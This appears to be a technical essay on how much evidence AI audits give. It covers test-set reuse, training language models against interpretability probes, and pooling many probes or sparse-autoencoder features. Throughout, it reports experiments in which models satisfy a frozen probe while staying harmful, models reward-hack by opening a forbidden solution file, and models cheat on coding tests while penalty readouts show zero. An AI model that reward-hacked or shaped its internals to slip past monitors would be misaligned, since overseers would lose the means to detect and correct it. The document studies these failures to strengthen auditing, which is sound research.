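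Competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers set aside a second test set from the start. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings across 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the result surprising because thousands of teams can enter a single competition. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

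Later studies of tuning agree. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that tuning on a validation set did not harm performance on new data in about 60% of the runs it analysed. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings using the test data. Scores rose on every benchmark, but often by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models stayed essentially the same. This is weaker evidence about repair than the number of models suggests, because each search picked the best of 30 random settings, which is at most 4.9 bits of selection, and no setting depended on an earlier result.

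Part of the explanation is that researchers do not behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt suggest that someone who pays attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best is already following the Ladder without knowing it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that models making mostly the same mistakes amount to fewer separate attempts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while an audit with a yes/no answer has only two and so lacks that protection.

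Arora and Zhang base their explanation on a count of bits. They ask how long a description an expert would need to reproduce a modern model if the expert had learned nothing since the test set was created. The expert knows nothing about the test set, so if k bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^k that someone could have listed before the test set existed. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, they estimate between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count English text and how much the expert already knows. Both estimates are small compared with the 50,000 test images. The model's measured error was 4.49%, and with 95% confidence its true error is at most 7.4% under the lower estimate or 9.5% under the higher one.

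An audit team can also limit the leak by restricting its own responses, because b in the 2^b bound can be the length of the reports or the length of the responses, whichever is shorter. If the team commits in advance to a menu of eight standard repairs, such as removing a data source or adding a certain kind of training example, and picks one after each report, three rounds can lead to at most 512 different models, or 9 bits, however long the reports are. Under the 5% assumption, 212 prompts would keep the bound at 1%. This works only if the team keeps to the menu, since an engineer who designs a special fix for each finding can pass on far more than three bits a round.

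We should not expect audits to hold up as well as ImageNet. An audit may have a few hundred good prompts instead of 50,000 images, and its reports often describe the fault instead of giving one number. A stable ranking is also less reassuring for an audit, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that model is deceptive, while a researcher choosing the best image classifier doesn't mind if every score is 10 points too high. The benchmark studies also measured how far models had adapted to particular test examples, and did not look for models that had moved into a blind spot, which new examples of the same kind would miss too.

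When the bound on the false-pass rate exceeds 100%, a false pass could be certain in the worst case, but the actual rate may be far lower, and a developer can estimate it by experiment. Suppose a team builds 20 models with a known hidden objective and puts each one through the usual repair loop, run by people who do not know the objective. If three pass with the objective intact, the false-pass rate after repair is about 15%. If good models pass 90% of the time, a clean result would still provide about 2.6 bits of evidence. Twenty models give only a rough estimate, and the planted objectives may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by accident.

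## Training a model directly against a probe

In a repair loop, people read each audit report and decide what to change. A developer can skip that step by putting a probe's score into the training objective, so that every update to the weights pushes the score down. Like the penalty for failing a pass/fail test, this could turn bad models into good ones, or it could only hide the unwanted property from the probe. Experiments published in 2026 found both outcomes, sometimes with the same model and the same kind of probe.

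### What the optimiser receives

Take a linear probe for harmfulness. At each token of an answer (a word or part of a word), the probe computes a score

$$z=w\cdot h+b$$

where h holds the activations at one layer, w holds the probe's weights and b sets the threshold. A positive score means that the text looks harmful. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two of the models in these experiments, h and w each contain 4,096 numbers.

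A developer can use the probe's score as a reward. The model writes an answer, the probe scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers less likely. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, receives one number per answer, or one per token in some versions. It gets no information about which activations produced the score.

Alternatively, the developer can let gradients pass through the probe. The optimiser then receives, for every token, the rate at which the score changes with each of the 4,096 activations. That is about a million numbers for a 256-token answer, instead of one.

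Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give an equation that separates the two routes. In a simplified form, let S be the total score of an answer and π the probability that the model writes it. The gradient of the average score with respect to the model's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S]=\mathbb{E}\left[S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta S\right]$$

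The first term changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the probe's score for a fixed answer. Training with the probe's score as a reward uses only the first term. Training with gradients through the probe also uses the second, so it can lower the score without changing the model's output.

The million numbers contain a lot of repetition. The derivative of w·h with respect to h is w, so the gradient from a linear probe contains a copy of the probe's weights at each token. At 16 bits per weight, one copy leaks about 65,500 bits, which is everything about the probe except its threshold. In the repair loop, with a 1% false-pass rate, there was no guarantee after 6.6 leaked bits, so a clean result from this probe has no guarantee after the first update.

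### A frozen probe and an updated one

Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes as the only signal for making models safer in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. To reduce harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. To improve honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, and fitted the probes to examples of models lying when instructed to.

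With a single probe, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max(0,\,1+z_t)+\beta\,D(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

where T is the set of tokens in answers the model has just written. The probe term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The other term is the KL divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on ordinary harmless conversations, and it discourages training from damaging the model's general abilities. Its weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. Training was short, with 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, each based on answers to 16 prompts.

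When Libon and colleagues kept the probe frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe, as measured by StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores answers from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together to the safe side of the threshold, so an auditor using that probe would have wrongly passed these models.

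In another condition, they trained the probe further after each model update, using the same 1,500 answers but the current model's activations, and harmfulness fell substantially. The table shows scores on 40 held-out requests for the best checkpoint that kept 95% of the model's general ability.

| | Before training | Frozen probe | Updated probe | New probe after each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
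| Mistral | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Honesty also improved. Qwen's score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, and rose further with several probes at once.

The properties also remained detectable. Libon and colleagues fitted probes from scratch to the models trained with updated probes. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Libon and colleagues conclude that training on a model's internals need not undermine later audits.

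The trained models often gave odd answers to harmful requests, because the objective penalises harmful text without specifying a good answer. At most 1% of the selected models' responses were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, Llama said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Much of the other output, especially from Mistral, was broken text. The honesty training did not have this problem, and Qwen gave coherent answers that challenged false premises.

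The improvement in harmfulness was also easy to undo. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of their safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four lost their safety. Harmfulness in one rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides a small adjustment to the weights. The probe penalty therefore seems to have left even the better-behaved models close to harmful ones.

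### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a property is still detectable depends on how much of the detector the auditor may replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the auditor uses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same model |
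| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

Success at level 5 does not show that the trained model itself still represents the property. Libon and colleagues tested monitorability at level 2.

In Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The instructions gave a range containing the target and forbade the model to open a file that held the exact number. Opening the file was an easy way to earn the full reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

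The researchers then added a penalty based on a probe for forbidden file access. They tried it as a reward, with gradients through the probe, and as a reward computed on a separate frozen model. Each version suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96% to 98% of problems honestly. The change carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not been trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of attempts at these puzzles, while the penalised models did so in at most 0.4%.

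Fel and colleagues measured each probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden calls and its accuracy on permitted ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The original probe started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57 after 150 updates with gradients through the probe, but to between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other versions of the penalty. A refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint.

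We can convert these figures into bits of evidence if we assume that the probe errs equally often on forbidden and permitted calls. At 0.98, a clean reading is 49 times as likely for a permitted call as for a forbidden one, which is 5.6 bits. Training with gradients through the probe reduced this to 0.4 bits. Using the probe's score as a reward, without gradients, left between 2.7 and 3.2 bits, a loss of almost half. Refitting the probe restored the evidence to at least 5.0 bits.

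A probe can lose balanced accuracy just because its scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold, and moving the threshold would then restore the accuracy. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. The harmlessness experiment used AUROC and shows that gradients can damage the ranking too.

### The same models by two routes

Fel and colleagues repeated Libon and colleagues' harmlessness training with the same two starting points, data and KL weights. They compared training with gradients through a probe to training with rewards, including one based on the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. They computed this reward on a frozen copy of the original model.

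| How the score entered training | Harmfulness after training | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through a frozen probe | 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Gradients through a refitted probe | 0.05–0.07 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | Below 0.05 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 in a run with no penalty for harm. A refitted probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 in both kinds of run with gradients.

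The two papers therefore agree about the probes. Both found that training against a frozen probe leaves much of the harmful behaviour in place, that refitting the probe during training reduces that behaviour, and that a new probe still works afterwards. When Libon and colleagues concluded that monitoring survived, they meant monitoring with refitted probes. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe got worse, even in the runs where behaviour improved.

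The papers report different refusal rates, probably mostly because the teams measured at different points in training. Libon and colleagues reported that their selected models refused at most 6% of safe prompts. When Fel and colleagues replicated the method with a refitted probe, the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts after 50 updates. But the models answered 90% to 98% at the checkpoints Fel and colleagues selected for low harmfulness, subject to limits on lost ability and refusals. The method seems to have a good stopping point, which a developer has to find by watching the model's behaviour.

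At the selected checkpoints, training with the reward reduced harmfulness to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the probe loss. But the models trained with the reward refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, while those trained with the probe loss refused 2% to 10%.

Longer training made the differences larger. After 400 updates on Mistral with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, so a linear probe could still recover most of the information.

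With the reward, the original probe still scored 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers had become long moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. The optimisation pressure had shifted from the activations to the text, where over-optimisation is easier to notice because anyone can read the answers.

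### Whether the amount of selection explains the damage

In Countdown, the number of bits of selection on the behaviour did not determine how much the probe degraded. Going from peeking in 15% of attempts to none takes log2(1/0.85), or 0.23 bits per attempt. All the penalised models ended up with almost no peeking, so by this count they underwent nearly the same selection. But the original probe finished at 0.57 in one case and at 0.87 to 0.90 in the others.

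This count covers only peeking, and the models trained with gradients through the probe may have changed more in other ways. The KL divergence between each trained model's outputs and the original's would be a broader measure, but neither paper matched it across runs. Libon and colleagues fixed the weight on the KL term and did not report the divergence each model reached. Fel and colleagues used the same weights and set the strength of the reward relative to the size of the probe loss's gradient at the first update. After that, nothing kept the runs equally far from the original model. Zhou and Tao (2026) similarly argue in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that equal coefficients do not mean equal pressure when penalties enter training by different routes.

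A sweep over training strengths gives better evidence. Fel and colleagues varied the strength of the frozen-copy reward 24-fold on each model, and the original probe's AUROC always stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. Most of these strengths produced a checkpoint that met their limits on lost ability and refusals, and none of those checkpoints had harmfulness above 0.09. When they instead varied the strength of the probe loss, 80-fold on Mistral and 32-fold on Llama, the original probe's AUROC ended between 0.52 and 0.74. On Mistral, the weaker probe-loss settings left harmfulness at 0.16 to 0.30. Some probe-loss runs therefore changed the behaviour less but lowered the probe's AUROC more, which is hard to explain by the amount of selection alone. Each setting had only one random seed, but the AUROC ranges for the two methods do not overlap.

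Matching the output KL would not have settled the question. Two models can give every answer with the same probability, so that the KL divergence between their outputs is zero, and still have different activations, because later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones. A probe fitted to one model may then be useless on the other. Counting selection bits for whole models does not distinguish the two routes either. The count is enormous for both, because ordinary training would almost never have produced any of these final models.

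Counting the bits revealed about the probe gives no clearer answer. The Countdown run produced 76,800 answers, and at 16 bits per score their rewards could reveal up to 1.2 million bits, in principle more than enough to specify a linear probe with a few thousand weights. A single gradient reveals far more about the probe than a single score does, but over a long run either would reveal more bits than the repair-loop bound would allow.

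Training can use a probe's information more directly through gradients than through a reward. A reward can only raise or lower the probability of answers the model has already tried, and if the score falls, it is usually because the text has changed. Gradients through the probe act directly on the activations, and moving them away from w is often easier than changing what the model does. Fel and colleagues tested this by starting with a loss that affected the model only through its choice of words, then adding gradients from the fixed original probe. The probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The extra term also increased the total pressure, so this test is less conclusive than the sweep, but their results agree.

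*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a similar theoretical account, arguing that an interpretability tool undermines itself when its output directly trains the representations it reads. If the tool affects only a reward, and the reward does not directly alter those representations, "the loop doesn't close". Byrnes had in mind a brain-like design with separate systems for beliefs and desires. In a language model, a reward still updates weights that the probe depends on, which may explain why the original Countdown probe lost some accuracy even without gradients through the probe. A frozen copy of the model comes closer to breaking the loop.

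Byrnes later added that a reward can still reinforce deception that the tool misses if the model happens to try it, so a reward does not guarantee good behaviour. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, found this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic problems. A linear probe predicted whether its solutions were correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions, which is at most 2.6 bits of selection, raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Using it as the reward for further training lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 points, because the model learned to produce stylistic features that had only accompanied correct solutions.

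This student project used a very small model and a different task, so it does not contradict Fel and colleagues' results. Their training also did not rely on the probes alone. In Countdown, the task reward still favoured correct solutions, and in the harmlessness runs the KL term kept the model near its starting point. But a reward that leaves the probe accurate can still fail to produce the behaviour the developer wants.

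### What a clean reading is worth afterwards

Suppose an auditor receives a model whose developer trained it with gradients through a probe. If the scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier for ranking models, an average clean score carries 1.8 bits of evidence at an AUROC of 0.87. At an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.64, it carries less than 0.2 bits, so the auditor should ignore the original probe. Refitting the probe to an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 restores the evidence to between 1.4 and 1.7 bits.

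These bits are evidence about whether a given text is harmful, but not yet about whether the model is good. Libon and colleagues tested their refitted probes on labelled answers from existing datasets, most of which the trained models had not written. The results show that the models still represent harmfulness when they process harmful text. Even a completely harmless model could do so, and it may need to in order to recognise a harmful request. The AUROC of a new single probe was nearly the same whether the training had failed, with a frozen probe (0.88 and 0.90), or succeeded, with an updated one (0.87 and 0.90). The AUROC shows that the probe works, but the auditor still has to apply the probe to the model's own answers to learn whether the model is good.

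For a model trained against an updated probe, a clean reading on those answers is weak evidence, because training lowered their scores on each refitted probe in turn. The auditor's new probe, fitted by the same recipe to the same 1,500 examples, will probably be much like the last one used in training, so a good model and a bad model that had adapted to such probes would both tend to pass. A refitted probe would be a more independent check if the developer had trained against a frozen one. Updating the probe therefore makes the training work better but weakens the auditor's test of it.

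Zhou and Tao found that a model can have a low penalty score in training and still cheat often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on coding problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible tests. In one set of three runs, which differed only in random seed, the penalty was based on how early the model settled on its answer, not on a probe. The median penalty score was zero at the end of each run, but the share of cheating solutions ranged from 16% to 94%. They also tried an activation probe, which had an AUROC of 0.775 before training. During training, they read it at a different position in the text from where they had tested it. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, and all three models ended up cheating on more than 95% of problems.

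An auditor who refits a probe also needs labelled examples that resemble the behaviour being audited. After training, the honesty probes separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, refitted probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72. The AUROC was already 0.73 on the original model, so training did not cause the poor separation. Under the same normality assumption, an average clean score provides 6 to 8 bits on instructed lies and about half a bit on lies told under pressure.

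Refitting could also stop working if training against a long series of probes made the property undetectable to any linear probe. Fel and colleagues produced this effect in a small artificial network by repeatedly removing any linear trace they could find of an unwanted feature. When the removals were ten or fewer steps apart, linear probes could explain at most about 1% of the variation in the feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the feature as much as before. When the removals were at least 20 steps apart, a linear probe could explain 90% or more.

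The language models have not shown the same pattern so far, since a linear probe still worked after 400 updates. Penalising a score is also a weaker intervention than removing every linear trace of a feature. However, Libon and colleagues found that fitting a new probe from scratch after each update made harmfulness harder to detect in some later layers. The models were also small and trained briefly, so much longer training could plausibly produce the result seen in the artificial network.

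### Whether to train on internals at all

In the 2025 essay "The Most Forbidden Technique", Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to inspect how the model produced it. The title refers to training on those methods. As Byrnes quotes the argument, such training teaches a model to defeat the inspection method, and the developer can no longer see what the model is doing where it matters most. Mowshowitz wrote, "Those bits of optimization pressure from [T] are precious," where [T] is the inspection technique.

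An internal audit may reveal that training on outputs has gone wrong, but if training on internals goes wrong, the model can still pass the audit. The developer then has a model that behaves well in tests and passes the audit but may still be bad, and has no independent way to check. Each use of the audit in training risks weakening it as evidence, and the developer cannot easily measure by how much. In Countdown, the original probe's signal fell from 5.6 bits to 0.4 while the behaviour was improving, so good behaviour gave no warning of the loss.

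This problem gets worse over time. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Inspection removes the bad behaviours it catches, further training creates new ones, and after many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those inspection cannot catch. We would learn little about such a process from experiments with 50 updates.

In February 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued instead that studying how to use internals in training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree, and they give a good reason. Training on outputs rewards answers that look aligned, and a capable model may learn to produce them without having the intended motives. A developer might be able to use internals to specify properties that are hard to judge from the text, such as whether a model behaves well only because it is being watched. If that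 worked, it could raise the base rate of good models enough to more than make up for a weaker audit.

Training on outputs also makes tests less informative, since a model can learn to pass behavioural evaluations, yet nobody concludes that developers should stop doing it. Training on internals may be worse, but experiments have to establish that. Interpretability also includes many tools, and making one probe unreliable need not make the others unreliable. Fel and colleagues add that ordinary training can already make models harder to monitor, for instance when developers adjust rewards after noticing a model cheat. In practice, then, audits are not completely separate from training. If today's audits provide little reliable evidence about whole models, protecting them preserves less than Mowshowitz's argument assumes.

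Part of the disagreement is about scope. A rule for companies that train the most capable models could still allow experiments on small open ones, which don't affect the audits of a released model. Critics can reply that research makes a technique easier and more tempting to use before anyone knows what it breaks. Fel and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since they work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that describes steering what models learn as a long-term aim in *Intentional design*. They report the damage to the original probe plainly, but it would be good to see researchers with no stake in the method repeat the reward results.

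In the harmlessness runs, the original probe lost most of its value within 50 updates when gradients passed through it, which supports Mowshowitz on this point. The experiments also support Nanda's case for research, because behaviour improved, refitted probes recovered most of the signal, and the choice of route made a large difference that one would not have predicted from the general argument. Neither paper has tested Mowshowitz's main worry, that a capable model with a strong incentive to keep the unwanted property will find a way to do so if trained for long enough.

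*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers evaluate the model as it was before any training on internals, and trust the later version no more than that one. The later training then doesn't weaken the audit's evidence about the earlier model, but the audit cannot show whether that training removed a fault, and it could miss one that the training introduced. A developer who wants to claim an improvement needs a second audit kept out of training, and has to decide before training starts what to hold back for it.

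## Auditing with many probes or a list of sparse features

An audit that takes many readings might bear more selection than one that relies on a single probe score, since one reading may catch a model that another misses. An auditor could fit 16 probes instead of one, or use a sparse autoencoder to list which of thousands of features are active. But all these readings come from the same activations, so the gain depends on how often they are wrong together.

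### The size of a sparse code

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that reads chest X-rays. It has 12,288 features, and 64 of them are active for each token, which here is a patch of the image. A list of the active features can take up to

$$\log_2\binom{12288}{64}\approx 573\text{ bits}$$

per token, while a probe score with two decimal places takes 6.7.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. If L of D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about L(B + log2 D) bits. For an autoencoder on the small language model GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations at the same precision. The bound is loose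 because it includes bits for the order in which the message lists the features. That order carries no information, and ignoring it saves about 302 bits.

The real content is smaller still if some features are much more common than others. The shortest possible message has an average length equal to the entropy of what it describes, and common events need fewer bits. If all 12,288 features fired independently and equally often, with 64 active on average, the entropy would be about 577 bits, slightly above 573 because the number of active features can now vary. If instead half of the activity came from 128 common features, each active on a quarter of tokens, the entropy would be 424 bits. Ordinary words have similarly uneven frequencies, and *Latent Terms* (2026) reports word-like vocabularies with the same pattern inside models that match documents to search queries.

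Features that fire together reduce the information content further. Suppose an "animal" feature is active on 10% of tokens, and a "bird" feature is active on half of those and nowhere else. Describing the two separately takes 0.76 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest describing the bird feature only when the animal feature is active, which takes 0.57 bits per token in total.

However, a short code can be worse for auditing. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified model in which the true concepts are known. When two concepts often occur together, an autoencoder that may use only a few features at a time does best by merging them into one. Keeping them separate either requires more active features or makes the reconstruction less accurate. For example, if lies appeared mostly in works of fiction in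 a language model's training data, one feature might represent both lying and fiction, and an auditor who saw it fire would learn little about whether the model was lying.

An auditor can also read every layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders at all 26 layers of a language model, with a combined 425,984 features and about 100 active per layer. A list of the active features could take about 22,700 bits per token, but much of this is repetition because each layer passes most of its activations on to the next. As with any report, at most 1 bit of the list can be about whether the model is good.

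### Readings that share their errors

To see how much selection extra readings can bear, suppose that k probes each separate good models from bad ones by d standard deviations, and that the errors of any two probes have correlation r. The auditor averages the k scores. The average gap between good and bad models stays the same, but the errors partly cancel. If each error has variance 1, the variance of the average is

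$$\frac{k+k(k-1)r}{k^2}=\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The ranking calculation showed that one score can bear about d²/2 nats of selection, where d² is the squared gap divided by the variance of the error. Averaging therefore multiplies the selection that the audit can bear by

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same multiplier for the evidence in the combined forecasts of equally good experts whose errors are normally distributed. As k grows, the multiplier approaches 1/r. Kahn started from Bayes' rule, so under these assumptions no other weighting of the probes would beat a plain average.

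The table applies the formula to a probe with a 3σ gap, which bears 6.5 bits alone.

| Correlation between errors | Bits borne by 4 probes | Bits borne by 16 probes | Most that any number can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 104 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 20 | 42 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
| 0.44 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Even the modest figures would help a lot against a developer who ranks finished models. At a correlation of 0.3, going from one probe to 16 raises the number of bad models the developer would have to search from about 90 to about 480,000. But an auditor who wrongly treats the 16 probes as independent will count 104 bits of evidence instead of 19. In Kahn's simulations with ten experts, the rule that assumed independence worked well when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

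Once there are a few probes, r therefore matters more than their number. There seems to be no published measurement of r for the errors of probes across separately trained models, which this calculation needs. Related measurements suggest that it could be high. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.8 between the errors of different models on estimation questions. Both studies compared separate models, whereas an auditor's probes all read the same one.

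Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic text, each on a different 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was 0.25, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. They took this as a sign that the probes were diverse. If activations varied equally in every direction, the probes' errors would also have a correlation of 0.25. But real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so two probes with quite different weights can both pick up the same large variation. Similarity between weights is therefore a poor substitute for measuring r on models whose status is known.

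An auditor may be able to lower r by making the probes in different ways. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of training instructions explained most of the variation in probes' performance, so 16 probes trained with different instructions would probably be worth more than 16 fitted to different samples of the same data. Such probes may not be equally good, though, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the variance of a plain average only if all the errors have the same variance.

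### A blind spot in every probe

The formula also assumes normal errors, and a correlation averaged over ordinary models can hide a rare error that all the probes share. Suppose one bad model in 50 has the blind spot from the earlier example, but now scores 3σ cleaner on every probe, and the probes' errors are otherwise independent. The correlation is then only 0.15, and the formula predicts that an audit with enough probes can bear about 35 bits of selection. But a batch of 50 bad models has a 64% chance of including one with the blind spot, and adding probes, like adding prompts, only makes that model more likely to get the cleanest score. The audit fails after about 5.6 bits of searching, however many probes the auditor adds.

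An audit that requires every probe to give a clean reading, instead of averaging the readings, is also sensitive to shared errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 in the normal variables that drive the errors, this happens once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, once in 67. If the advisers were probes that each missed 30% of bad models, finding a bad model that passed all 14 would take about 24 bits of selection with independent errors, 11 bits with a correlation of 0.2, and 6 bits with a correlation of 0.5.

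### Searching thousands of features for one sign

Unlike a set of probes, a feature inventory consists mostly of features that have nothing to do with deception. Suppose one feature separates good and bad models by 3σ, the auditor doesn't know which, and all the features have independent normal noise. The auditor flags a model if any feature exceeds a common threshold. To keep passing 90% of good models, the auditor must raise that threshold as the number of features grows.

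| Features watched | Threshold | Bad models that the telling feature catches | Evidence in a clean result, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3σ | 96% | 4.4 |
| 120 | 3.1σ | 45% | 0.9 |
| 12,288 | 4.3σ | 10% | 0.15 |

Here, a report thousands of times wider gives much less evidence than one well-chosen reading. The wide report is useful when the auditor could not have chosen that reading in advance, because a single probe for the wrong property gives no evidence. It helps if the auditor can narrow the list first, or look for a sign that appears in many features at once.

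### Training against several probes

A developer may want many probes for training as well as for auditing. In the honesty experiments by Libon and colleagues, training with one updated linear probe per layer raised Qwen's score on MASK from 0.47 to 0.63, and training with 16 per layer raised it to 0.75. Training used 16 layers at once, so the totals were 16 and 256 probes. With 16 nonlinear probes per layer, the score was 0.70.

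More probes seem to have helped, but we can't tell why from this experiment. The training loss adds up the penalties from all the probes at a layer, while the KL term that keeps the model near its starting point has the same weight regardless of the number of probes. Sixteen probes can therefore apply a larger total penalty than one, relative to the KL term, as well as cover more directions. The scores also come from only 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.75 is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Libon and colleagues also used MASK scores to choose which checkpoint to report.

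The number of probes hardly mattered for harmfulness. Libon and colleagues trained Mistral against 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updated nonlinear probes, and the trade-off between harmfulness and general ability was almost the same in every run, though 64 probes did slightly better. A single linear probe did about as well as the rest. Extra probes may add little because an updated probe already covers many directions over time. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions during training.

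Using 16 frozen probes instead of one did not prevent the models from satisfying the probes while staying harmful. Extra linear probes offer so little protection because a single shift in the activations can satisfy them all. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so if up to 4,096 probes have linearly independent weights, adding one fixed vector to every activation can change each probe's score by any desired amount. The later layers may have to compensate for the shift, but Libon and colleagues observed such a shift with a single frozen probe.

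The independent errors in the formula come from models not trained against the probes. Training with gradients through the probes can make all the errors point the same way. An r measured before that training then no longer applies, and neither do the figures of 19 and 104 bits.

Wehner and Fritz compared one probe with ten in a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, again on toxicity. In one method, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and was trained to prefer the one the probes scored as least toxic over the one they scored as most toxic. The probes were used only to choose the answers, and no gradients passed through them. In the other method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty passed gradients through frozen probes. The table shows the results, with AUROCs for probes that took no part in training and for new probes fitted afterwards.

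| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation with penalty, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation with penalty, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% or 23% of answers were toxic, and imitation without a penalty raised this to 38%. Ten probes changed behaviour no more than one did. Wehner and Fritz call the benefit of extra probes marginal and suggest they are largely unnecessary when the auditor can fit new ones.

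The difference between the first two rows looks larger in bits. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.938 corresponds to 3.4 bits of evidence in an average clean reading, and 0.994 to 9.1 bits. This gain would be large if real, but each result comes from one training run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the measurements were noisy. The gain also did not appear with the method that uses gradients, where the new probes did slightly worse after training against ten probes than against one.

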